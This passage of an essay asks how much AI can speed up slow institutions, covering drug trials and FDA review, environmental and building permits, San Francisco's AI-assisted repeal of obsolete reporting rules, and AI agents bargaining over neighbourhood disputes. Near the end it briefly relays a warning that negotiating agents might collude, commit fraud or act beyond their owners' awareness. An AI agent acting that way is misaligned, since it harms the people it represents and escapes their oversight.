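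Britain offers a rough test of what happens when the knowledge already exists, because its factories electrified later than American ones and could copy designs that worked. Parliament created a national electricity board only in 1926, and the board built most of the grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright see this quick catch-up as a common advantage of countries that follow a pioneer.

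But British manufacturing gained much less from electrification. Productivity growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that one reason was education, since Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement. Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, so education was not the only difference. Britain could learn how to electrify its factories from American engineering journals, but it had to wait for Parliament to organise the power supply, and even then it gained less than America had.

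Abundant intelligence could have trained the British workers as well as designed their factories. It could also have helped the negotiators who spent years on the size of a container, because choosing workable dimensions is an engineering problem and a machine could have compared thousands of designs in a day. But the parties also had to agree whose existing boxes, ships and cranes would become obsolete.

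Better foresight can make agreement harder. The Pacific dockworkers accepted new machinery in 1960 without knowing that computers would later do much of their paperwork. An AI adviser might have warned them. The union could then have bargained for those jobs from the start, which might have prevented fifty years of disputes. But the union could also have demanded more than the employers would pay, or refused to sign.

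AI's ability to act distinguishes it from these earlier technologies more than its ability to plan does. Outsiders made two of these changes, the trucker McLean in shipping and a phone company in payments, and neither had to persuade the old industry's managers to reorganise. If AI could found and run companies, thousands of outsiders like McLean might each try a different way round an obstacle at the same time. Owners of old factories could refuse to rebuild, but they would lose customers to new firms that had never installed a shaft. In industries open to new competitors, this could make change much faster than in any of the four cases.

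Even so, McLean needed berths, dockworkers and eventually a standard his competitors would accept. Safaricom already had a phone network, money from its British partner Vodafone and a government willing to listen. An AI system that ran a payment company would need a licence, which for now a person or a company would have to hold. Lawmakers could allow the system to hold the licence itself, but that would require another reform.

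M-Pesa suggests how much time abundant intelligence could still save. Safaricom waited about six months for the central bank's letter while officials asked questions, engineers tested the system and lawyers studied the Banking Act. If machines had done all that work overnight, the service might have opened in September 2006 instead of March 2007, provided someone at the central bank had been willing to sign that soon.

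## Drug development when discovery speeds up and trials do not

A company with a promising drug waits much longer than the six months or so that Safaricom waited for its letter, and the regulator's decision takes up only a small part of that time. Developing a drug takes 13 to 15 years and costs more than $2.5 billion, including the money lost on failures, according to Alucozai, Fondrie and Sperry in *From Data to Drugs*. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter human trials win approval from the FDA, the US regulator.

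### From target to approved drug

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and then look for a molecule that changes how it behaves. If the molecule seems safe in cells and animals, a company tests it on people in three phases. The table uses the FDA's figures for these phases, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Step | Usual time | Share that move on | What takes the time |
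|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Often about 3 years before AI | Varies widely | Mostly thinking, with laboratory tests between designs |
| Tests in cells and animals | Months or more | Varies widely | Biology |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Permission to start, then biology |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Finding patients, then biology |
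| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Finding patients, then biology |
| FDA review | 6 to 10 months once the FDA accepts the application | Most | The institution |

The phase 3 pass rate looks too low. If 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2 and 10 per cent of all drugs win approval, then about 43 per cent of drugs that start phase 3 must succeed.

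Most of the thinking in drug development comes at the start, and AI has already shortened that stage. In CNA's November 2026 news report *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, Novartis puts the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate at 18 months to two years, down from three years. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, each lasting eight weeks. It now needs three four-week rounds, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12.

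The later steps have not kept up. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports that total development times are as long as at any point in the past decade. *Uneven Frontiers*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, reports that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled over ten years while approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Most of that happened before AI could have made much difference, so it is weak evidence about AI-designed drugs. But it suggests that more candidates of the same quality would not produce many more medicines.

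### AI-designed drugs in 2026

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company that follows the field. IntuitionLabs also cites an analysis from a cancer conference that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 and only eight phase 2. In a later count, in March 2026, researchers found 129 drugs at 69 companies.

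The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive the inflammation. Takeda tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries. Patients were randomly assigned to zasocitinib, a placebo or an older pill, apremilast, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. After 16 weeks, Takeda reports, 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib in the first trial had clear or almost clear skin, against 32 per cent on apremilast and 11 per cent on the placebo. The second trial gave almost the same result. The FDA expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

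People disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-discovered.

Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI found both the target and the molecule. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The phase 2 trial divided 71 patients among three doses and a placebo. MedPath reports that over 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. Each group had fewer than twenty patients, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of that difference.

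It is also too early to know whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often. IQVIA found that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed phase 1 in the latest three years, slightly above the FDA's general figure. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase 2 rate of 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, but warns that the data are limited. If the 45 per cent came from 20 drugs, for example, ordinary drugs would do at least as well about one time in ten by luck. There have been failures too. A drug for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics never got beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

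Even a higher success rate would not make each trial shorter. Insilico's chief executive says in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that his company can get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The first patient in the phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, and the company hopes for approval in September 2030. Its schedule for those 48 months is as follows.

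| Stage of rentosertib's phase 3 plan | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients at about 50 hospitals | 26 | Finding patients and opening hospitals to the trial |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 | Biology |
| Produce the first results | 1 | Mostly thinking |
| Prepare the application | 3 | Mostly thinking |
| FDA review | 6 | The institution |

If AI did all the thinking overnight, approval would come in May 2030 instead of September. Faster enrolment could save much more time. Under the plan, each hospital enrols about one patient every four months. Doubling the number of hospitals could in principle halve the 26-month enrolment period, but each new hospital would need a contract, an ethics review and trained staff, and all the hospitals would be looking for people with the same uncommon disease. AI could search medical records for suitable patients at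 hospitals that allow it.

### Would better drugs pass faster?

Amodei accepts that trials involve needless bureaucracy, but he thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge trial to show whether it does more good than harm. Drugs that work very well go through faster. He therefore expects better drugs to take about a year from start to finish, leaving time for several attempts at a disease within a decade.

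The statistics support him on the size of trials. Let δ be a drug's average benefit and σ the usual variation in results between patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual standard of proof, a trial needs roughly

16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group. A drug whose benefit is a tenth of the variation needs 1,600 patients in each group, while one with five times that benefit needs only 64.

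Zasocitinib is a good test because it works very well. By a version of the same formula, fewer than ten patients per group would usually have been enough to show that it beats a placebo. Takeda enrolled 1,801 patients in the two trials and nearly 3,000 in the whole phase 3 programme.

One reason for testing so many more people is safety. If nobody among 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. With 300 patients, they could rule out only rates above one in 100. A drug's benefits don't change these numbers, although doctors will accept more risk from a drug that saves lives than from one that clears the skin. Under international guidelines, companies should treat about 1,500 people with a drug meant to be taken for years, at least 100 of them for a full year. Developing such a drug within a year, from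 start to finish, is therefore impossible unless regulators change the guidelines or accept other evidence about late side effects. A one-year timeline is more plausible for a drug that treats an infection patients recover from, or die of, within weeks.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, criticises Amodei's forecast in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She thinks he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and shipping samples take about as long for a good drug as for a bad one. She accepts that AI will probably design better drugs, but expects these slow steps to determine which ones get developed.

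Her best example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase 3 about 84 per cent of the time, against an average of 58 per cent for all diseases. People hope AI will bring this kind of improvement, yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. The trials have to wait for patients to break bones, which even people at high risk seldom do. These trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

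A much better drug would reduce those numbers. A trial needs about 630 fractures to detect a drug that prevents a fifth of them, but only about 65 to detect one that prevents half. So Teslo goes too far when she treats speed as largely independent of a drug's quality. But the company has to pay for the trial before it knows how good the drug is, and investors have mostly invested elsewhere. Teslo cites an estimate that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in research by 7 to 23 per cent.

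Better drug candidates could also help even if trials ran no faster. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from a tenth to a fifth, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce twice as many medicines. But this could mean more work for hospitals and regulators. If 45 of every 100 drugs passed phase 2 instead of 29, companies would need to run 55 per cent more phase 3 trials, which are the largest and most expensive, or start fewer drugs.

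### Measuring something sooner

Trials could finish earlier if they measured a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that reliably predicts the benefit patients care about. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures and changes much sooner. AI could help find such markers by comparing data from many trials.

According to Teslo, the effort to qualify bone density as a marker for osteoporosis trials took 12 years because of institutional rather than scientific obstacles. Rival companies held the data, no company had much reason to pay for a marker that all its competitors could use, and the approval process was long and obscure. An AI system could have analyzed the data quickly, but somebody would first have had to persuade the companies to share it.

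AI has also let companies skip a step on their own. Sanofi told CNA that AI helped it move an asthma drug, lunsekimig, forward without a separate study to choose the dose, and that this saved at least a year. This is Sanofi's own account, but a year is more than Insilico could save by automating all the thinking in its phase 3 plan.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines show

Amodei's main evidence that drug development can move quickly is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. The science of mRNA vaccines was decades old by then, and Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteers received it in March, and phase 3 began in late July. The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, for emergency use in December and fully approved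 it the following August.

Companies saved months by overlapping steps they normally take in order. They had large trials ready to start as soon as early results allowed. The American government paid several companies to begin manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived.

Companies don't usually overlap their steps like this because most drugs fail. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and is worthless if the drug fails, but having it ready early adds $60 million in profit if the drug succeeds. With a 58 per cent chance of success, building early loses about $7 million on average. With an 84 per cent chance, it gains about $34 million. So if AI made success much more likely, companies would have a reason to overlap their steps without government money. Teslo's distinction leaves out this link between the quality of drugs and the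 speed of development.

The vaccines had other advantages that most drugs lack. They worked extremely well, and the disease was spreading fast. Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people reached its main result after only 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. An osteoporosis trial of the same size would still take years to record enough fractures.

Meeting Amodei's two-month timeline would have required looser safety rules as well as faster paperwork. The FDA wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after their second dose, which came three or four weeks after the first. A government could have chosen to accept less evidence in an emergency, but that would have put healthy people at more risk.

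### Australia's notification scheme

Australia has eased one step in drug development, the approval of early trials. In the United States, a company typically needs approval from an ethics board and must also apply to the FDA before it first tests a new drug in people. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee with scientific expertise has approved them. The company only has to notify the national regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it.

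Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones. Her figure is a rough guide because it comes from informal interviews with industry leaders, who have an interest in lighter regulation. The FDA has just 30 days to object to an application, which suggests that much of the American delay comes from preparing the application. AI could speed up that preparation without any reform.

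A faster start would help most if companies learn from early trials and go back to improve the drug. Teslo thinks they should, because AI models trained on cells and animals need data from people to get much better. Suppose each round takes six months to redesign the drug, six to get permission and prepare the hospital, and six to run the trial. Four rounds take 72 months. If AI removes the redesign time, they take 48, and an Australian scheme that halves the time for permission and preparation cuts that to 36. The scheme saves 12 months with or without AI, which is a sixth of 72 months but a quarter of 48.

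American companies can already bypass the FDA's first review by running an early trial in Australia and using the results at home later, but they still have to satisfy the FDA before approval. Running the early trial abroad also doesn't shorten the 26 months that Insilico expects to spend finding patients for phase 3, or the year it must then wait for the last patient to finish.

### A privacy law that slowed trials

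Rules made for other purposes can also slow trials. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, limits how organisations collect and share personal data. The economists Jennifer Kao and Sukhun Kang compared drug companies that had relied heavily on European trial sites with those that had relied on them less. According to their abstract, published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the companies that had relied more on European sites started fewer trials after the law, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites.

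Companies also ran fewer trials together. They formed fewer new partnerships, and most of the decline was among younger firms. Work with existing partners rose slightly, possibly because those partners already had agreements and trusted each other with data. Cheap legal advice could help a young firm draft such an agreement, but its new partner might still refuse if it feared a fine.

The study measures a drawback of the law and doesn't try to value the privacy that patients gained. It shows how a problem in one field, here trial reform, can be nested inside a problem in another. A health ministry that copied Australia's scheme could still find hospitals reluctant to share records, and it can't rewrite a privacy law that also covers banks, shops and social media. The law may also limit the patient data available to train AI models, so it could slow both the trials and the development of better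 drugs that would make trials more successful.

### Changes at the FDA

The FDA changed several of its practices in 2025 and 2026, and AI prompted some of the changes. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, partly with AI models that predict whether a drug is toxic. That June it gave its staff an AI assistant to help them read and summarise documents. It later agreed on ten principles with the European Medicines Agency for using AI in drug development, after receiving more than 1,500 submissions that involved AI, according to PYMNTS.

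The change that promised the largest speed-up was meant to serve national priorities, such as making drugs in America. In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, created vouchers that offered a review in one or two months to companies whose products served those priorities. A one-month review would bring rentosertib's approval forward by five months. But Makary has since left, and BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reported in November 2026 that the programme may be winding down. Companies whose trials take four years will find it hard to plan around a faster review that depends on one commissioner's support.

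The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that the FDA will have more drugs to assess and that companies will ask for shorter or smaller trials because AI made the discovery faster. But finding a drug faster does not make it more likely to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and trials pass 80 per cent of the good drugs and 2.5 per cent of the useless ones. Doctors then get 80 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. If weaker trials pass 10 per cent of the useless drugs, doctors get 90 useless drugs, more than the number of good ones.

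If AI had raised the number of drugs that work from 100 to 500, the same weak trials would pass 400 good drugs and 50 useless ones, which might be acceptable. But the FDA can learn whether AI has improved the odds that much only from proper trials of many AI-designed drugs, and by late 2026 very few had completed even phase 2.

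## Whether AI can repair permits, legal codes and bargaining

AI has so far sped up drug development mostly by doing work that existing rules allowed. It could do much more for medicine, housing and government if it also helped people change the rules. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an essay on Amodei's forecasts, argues that reforming American health care or military procurement requires political will that has been missing, since people have had creative ideas for both for decades. That is plausible for two such large systems, but permits, legal codes and disputes between neighbours involve a great deal of reading and writing, which AI can now do for little money.

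### Federal environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It often applies to a wind farm, for example, because the developer wants to build on federal land or has asked for a federal loan. NEPA review has three levels.

| Review | When an agency uses it | How long it takes |
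|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | This type of action doesn't normally have a significant effect | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | The effect is unlikely to be significant, or the agency doesn't know | 9.6 months on average at the Department of Transportation; the legal limit is 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | The effect may well be significant | A median of 2.2 years in 2024; the legal limit is 2 years, or 3 for very complex actions |

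The two longer durations come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the reviews. The Council's average for assessments is probably too low, because it covers only those the department both began and finished between 2021 and 2023.

Until the rules changed in 2025, an agency preparing an impact statement would normally take these steps:

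1. It announced the project and asked the public and other agencies what it should study.
2. Its staff or consultants studied the likely effects, compared alternatives and published a draft.
3. It gave the public several weeks to comment.
4. It answered the comments and published the final statement.
5. It waited at least 30 days before announcing its decision. In practice the median wait was 2.8 months.

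AI could do much of the writing and sort the public's comments. If that work took 8 of the typical 26 months, the other 18 would remain for field surveys, consultation between agencies and public comment. Nobody may be working on the statement in some of those months, because the Council's figures include pauses, which can happen when the developer, the agency or Congress fails to act.

PermitAI, a project at the government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, aims to speed up environmental reviews with AI. It has gathered more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 reviews, many of which agencies had kept in scattered databases and in formats computers couldn't read. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, used the collection to study about 32,000 reviews of energy projects for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. They found that 91 per cent were categorical exclusions,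 the shortest kind of review. Drafting the longer documents faster would therefore affect few projects, though these tend to be the largest. Most solar farms need no federal review, because about 95 per cent of American solar capacity is on private land.

Agencies could also save time by studying a whole region or programme once and then writing shorter reviews of each project within it. Zapatka and Landau found that impact statements based on such initial studies took less time than ordinary ones, but they didn't count the time spent on the initial studies. Only about 12 per cent of the longer reviews of low-carbon energy used this approach. AI could make the initial studies cheaper without any change in the law.

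The median time for an impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Most of that fall had happened by 2021, when the median was 2.5 years. Neither the current deadlines nor AI can explain the early improvement, because Congress did not set those deadlines until 2023 and agencies had no AI that could draft a review in 2021.

The law changed much more in 2025. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a proposed oil railway did not have to study the drilling and refining that might follow. The Council withdrew its regulations after another court found that it had no power to issue binding ones. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026) credits these two decisions with the Trump administration's progress in overhauling permits. Congress also let developers pay extra for a one-year deadline on an impact statement. By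 June 2026 more than 60 agencies had changed or were changing their procedures, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026).

It is too early to say how much time all this has saved. Some energy developers report that draft impact statements now arrive 30 to 50 per cent sooner, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*. But Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permits in government for decades, told E&E News that the government hasn't released enough data to show whether the whole process is faster. Even if it is, the courts, Congress and the White House intervened while agencies were starting to use AI, so simply comparing dates can't isolate AI's effect.

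The legal changes have one clear advantage over a drafting tool in that they reduce how much an agency has to study. AI might write a chapter on oil refining in an afternoon, but the Supreme Court's ruling lets the agency leave it out, and opponents will find it harder to win a lawsuit over the omission. An agency that expects to be sued over every gap has a reason to study more than it needs to, however quickly AI can write.

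### Building permits and cheap objections

A city building permit is usually a smaller matter. The owner submits drawings, and officials check the planned use and height, structure, fire safety, and water and sewer connections. If they find a fault, the architect corrects the drawings and resubmits them. Suppose each check takes four weeks, each correction takes two, and a house needs three rounds of checking. The permit then takes 16 weeks. If software found every fault before the owner first applied, the permit would take four weeks, without the city changing any rule or hiring anyone.

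After the fires of January 2025, officials in Los Angeles began offering owners software of this kind, made by the Australian company Archistar. This is a good use for AI because owners and officials both want applications to be correct. AI helps less where officials can reject a plan that meets every written rule, or where neighbours can demand a hearing.

It also wouldn't start a project that can't pay for itself. SFist's *SF Supes Reduce Affordable Housing Requirement* (2026) describes a San Francisco analysis that found no housing project in the city was financially feasible. The city's controller mainly blamed construction costs, interest rates and trouble raising finance. Faster permits would reduce the interest developers pay while they wait. On land worth $10 million, at 8 per cent interest, cutting the wait by 12 weeks would save about $185,000. That could make a project profitable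 if it was only slightly short, but not if it was short by millions of dollars.

Opponents of a building can use AI too. In Britain, a service called Objector uses it to look for grounds to oppose a planning application and then writes the letter. Suppose a new block of flats would cost a neighbour $4,000 in lost light, and an objection has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it. The objection is worth $200 to the neighbour, who won't pay a lawyer $500 to write it but might well pay $20 for an AI letter.

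The builder can also answer more cheaply, so the extra arguments may partly cancel out, as they could between companies competing for a licence. The planning office still has to deal with both sides. At 15 minutes per letter, an official would need 250 hours to read 1,000 letters, compared with 12.5 hours for 50. AI could group the letters and show that they raise only 30 different points. But a hearing at which 1,000 people each have a right to speak for two minutes would still last about 33 hours if they all spoke.

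Equal access to AI may therefore favour whichever side gains from delay. A builder who pays interest every week can lose money even when an objection fails, while the objector loses only $20. A city could protect builders by limiting the grounds for objection or the time allowed, but that would mean changing the law, and residents would have good reason to oppose it.

Making it easier to object would also help some people who deserve a hearing. A tenant with two jobs may have no time to read a 200-page application, and an AI system could tell her that the drains would flood her street. It could also help people who want to live in the new flats write letters of support.

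### Searching San Francisco's laws

Officials have to find an obsolete rule before they can repeal it. San Francisco's codes and resolutions contain about 16 million words, and until recently officials could search them only by keyword. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) built a tool called STARA at Stanford University to search laws more reliably, and they describe it in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*. STARA first divides a code into provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references each one depends on. A language model then decides whether each provision fits the question, and the tool organises the results.

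The city attorney's office used the tool to search for every provision that required a city department to write a report. It found 528, up from about 177 in 2000. Lawyers then asked departments which reports were still useful. The table shows the result, based on the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025).

| Required reports | What the city attorney proposed |
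|---|---|
| 140 | Delete |
| 34 | Combine with others, require less often or otherwise change |
| 314 | Keep |
| 40 | No proposal, because an ordinance couldn't change them or the city was already dealing with them |

One deleted provision required a report every two years on newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. The city's charter or voter-approved measures required some of the 40 reports. The city can't repeal those requirements by ordinance, so they are nested in a stricter sense than the rest.

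The search was worth doing. City Attorney David Chiu said that without the tool "it's likely a project we would never have undertaken". In an example from NVIDIA, whose chips ran the tool, a search that would have taken two people 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000 took the tool 20 minutes and cost 86 cents. The tool also found all 111 of the city's known commissions and 33 more, which helped a task force that voters had created to reduce the number of commissions. A search of federal law found more than 11,000 required reports, including thousands missing from Congress's official list.

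Repeal took much longer. The city attorney introduced the ordinance in June 2025, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, adopted it on 21 July 2026. By then it was 362 pages long. Mission Local (2026) reports that the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, and a member of her staff had trouble working out what some parts of it changed. The official summary didn't mention every change. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, used the AI system Claude to understand the ordinance. The board postponed its first vote by two weeks and then passed the ordinance seven to four, with Melgar against.

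AI had helped both to prepare the ordinance and to read it, but the supervisors still disagreed. Melgar supported the ordinance's purpose and accepted most of the changes. Claude helped her find the changes that raised questions she thought the board should discuss, such as whether the city still needed to track equal pay for women. Helping people read a reform more closely can slow it down, because they see what they would be agreeing to.

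### A law that may not exist

Officials sometimes follow a rule that may not exist because they can't prove that it doesn't. In an interview with UX Magazine, Pahlka discussed the fax machines at the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. Many people there want to get rid of them but believe that some law forbids it. Pahlka doubts that such a law exists. She suspects that a memo or regulation from the 1980s required the agency to receive certain information only by a highly secure method, and that somebody decided this meant fax. She calls such beliefs "folk law", and they are one result of the cascade of rigidity she describes elsewhere.

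A lawyer who finds no law requiring the machines may still advise keeping them, because nothing explicitly permits the agency to remove them. Pahlka thinks language models could help staff trace the belief in such a law to its source and disprove it themselves. Suppose officials think the law is as likely to exist as not, and that a search would find an existing law 95 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the law exists falls from 50 per cent to just under 5, which is low enough for a reasonable manager to act on.

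However, the search can cover only documents the agency has digitised, and a memo from the 1980s may be in a filing cabinet. A manager who fears blame, like those who insist on all 300 security controls, may also refuse to accept even a 5 per cent risk. Search alone should work best where the person who runs it can make the change, or where a superior wants the change and needs only the evidence.

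Pahlka also tells of an official who had to send carbon copies to another agency and assumed that the agency insisted on them. Staff at the other agency hated the copies and thought the sender insisted on them. A colleague of Pahlka's resolved the misunderstanding without AI by going to the other agency and asking.

Institutions may not act on what an AI system finds. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a trial of an AI system that identified fake firms for a tax department. Inspectors visited the addresses and confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was still slow and inconsistent in dealing with them because it had no clear procedure for acting on the system's warnings.

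### Letting AI agents bargain

Neighbours who object to a building might accept it if they were paid. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone knew who had which rights, people could settle such disputes between themselves. Suppose a building is worth $1 million to its builder and would cost 50 neighbours $10,000 each, or $500,000 in total. If the builder has the right to build, the neighbours can't offer enough to stop it. If each neighbour has a right to refuse, the builder can pay each of them $15,000 and still gain $250,000. The building goes up in both cases, and the rights determine only whether the neighbours are compensated.

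In practice, bargaining is expensive. If each neighbour needs a lawyer who charges $12,000, the negotiations cost $600,000, which is more than the $500,000 everyone together would gain from the building, so no deal is worth making. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter proposes that AI agents could negotiate and make contracts for people. If each agent cost $20, the same negotiations would cost $1,000. The commenter thinks this could help people settle disputes over harms and pay for shared benefits with less need for a central authority.

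Agents might also find better deals. Suppose moving the top floor back from the street would cost the builder $30,000 but halve the harm to the neighbours, saving them $250,000. Fifty people at a public meeting might never think of this, but an agent that knew what each neighbour minded most could propose it within minutes.

Agents can't sell rights if nobody knows who has them. Suppose a court has yet to decide whether the neighbours can block the building, and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If the neighbours win, they can sell their consent for $750,000, so they want at least $525,000 to settle now. The builder sees only a 30 per cent chance of having to pay and will offer at most $225,000. AI could help by forecasting the ruling. If both sides trusted a forecast that gave the neighbours a 40 per cent chance, both would value the claim at $300,000 and would save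 legal fees by settling. But each side's agent would have a reason to dispute any forecast that hurt its client.

Bluffing is harder to overcome. Each neighbour who can refuse has a reason to exaggerate their loss. If all 50 demand $25,000, the total is $1.25 million, the builder gives up and everyone loses a worthwhile deal. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no general solution even between one buyer and one seller. If each knows only their own value and can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary way of bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money, however clever the negotiators are.

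AI could still weaken the proof's assumption that losses are private. A computer model can calculate how much light a building will block, and recent house sales show roughly what light is worth. Such estimates would make it harder for neighbours to exaggerate their losses. They would work less well for a neighbour who loves the view, since only she knows how much she would miss it.

Unequal power would affect the terms. A tenant who is behind on rent might put up with noise for $2,000 when a rich owner wouldn't put up with it for $20,000. The owner could also pay for a better agent. If objecting became easy, people who suffer no harm could make money by threatening to object and offering to stop for a fee. The commenter on Forethought's newsletter warns that agents might collude or commit fraud, and that people might lose track of what their agents are doing.

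The armed water sellers on Fukuyama's list show a further limit. A city could pay them to let the pipes through, and an AI agent could work out the lowest price they would take. But other gangs would learn from the payment that blocking a pipe is profitable. Coase's argument holds only if a government can protect the city's right to lay pipes, and a government that could do that could also have removed the sellers.

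### When an obstacle is a protection

A rule that slows one person down may protect another. San Francisco's ordinance reduced audits of the city's use of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Mission Local reports that Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected because she considered frequent audits crucial to civil liberties. Melgar said that eliminating reports involved "policy decisions". If they are right, a tool that flags the audit as a burden has found a disagreement about how closely the city should watch its police and officials, rather than a fault in the code. Voters elect supervisors to settle such disagreements.

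The same objection applies to permits and bargaining. The comment period that delays a power line also gives people living along the route time to learn about it. Some conflicts remain even when everyone understands them perfectly. On the day of its first vote on the reports, the board reduced the share of affordable homes that developers must normally include from 15 per cent to 5. Fielder won a higher figure of 8 per cent for the Mission District, which she said had lost thousands of Latino families. Her amendment passed six to five. A better forecast of building costs might have changed some supervisors' minds, but it couldn't have settled how much weight to give existing residents over people who need new homes.

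Keeping a rule is also a political choice, however, and often nobody has made it deliberately. No supervisor had recently decided that the city needed a report on newspaper racks. The search let the board decide, and the first proposal kept 64 per cent of the reports it could have changed as they were. In the two weeks before the vote, supervisors restored several reports that the ordinance would have removed, including those on sexual harassment and on domestic violence data from the police and prosecutors. This suggests that AI can find rules to reconsider while elected officials still decide what to do with them.

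Delay and paperwork can also hide a choice that politicians would rather not defend. Pahlka gives the example of benefits that people qualify for but can't get without a lot of paperwork. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to $2,000 each, but only half manage to apply. The programme costs $100 million instead of $200 million. If AI assistants completed everyone's forms, the government would have to find another $100 million, pay each person less or make fewer people eligible. Pahlka would prefer that the government make this choice openly, because paperwork tends to exclude those with the most difficult lives, who may need the money most.

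The reply works only if elected officials understand what they are voting on. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone but the public had been able to comment on the ordinance. The city could have voted first on the reports that were plainly obsolete and dealt with the disputed ones separately. Someone would still have had to decide which were disputed, and changing an audit from every year to every five years can look routine. Separate votes also make it harder to trade one change for another, which complementary reforms sometimes require.

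Calvillo told supervisors that she would send overly complex legislation back to the city attorney to divide into "bite-sized ordinances". That should make each change easier to understand, but if an AI search finds hundreds of outdated rules, the board will have many more ordinances to schedule, debate and pass.
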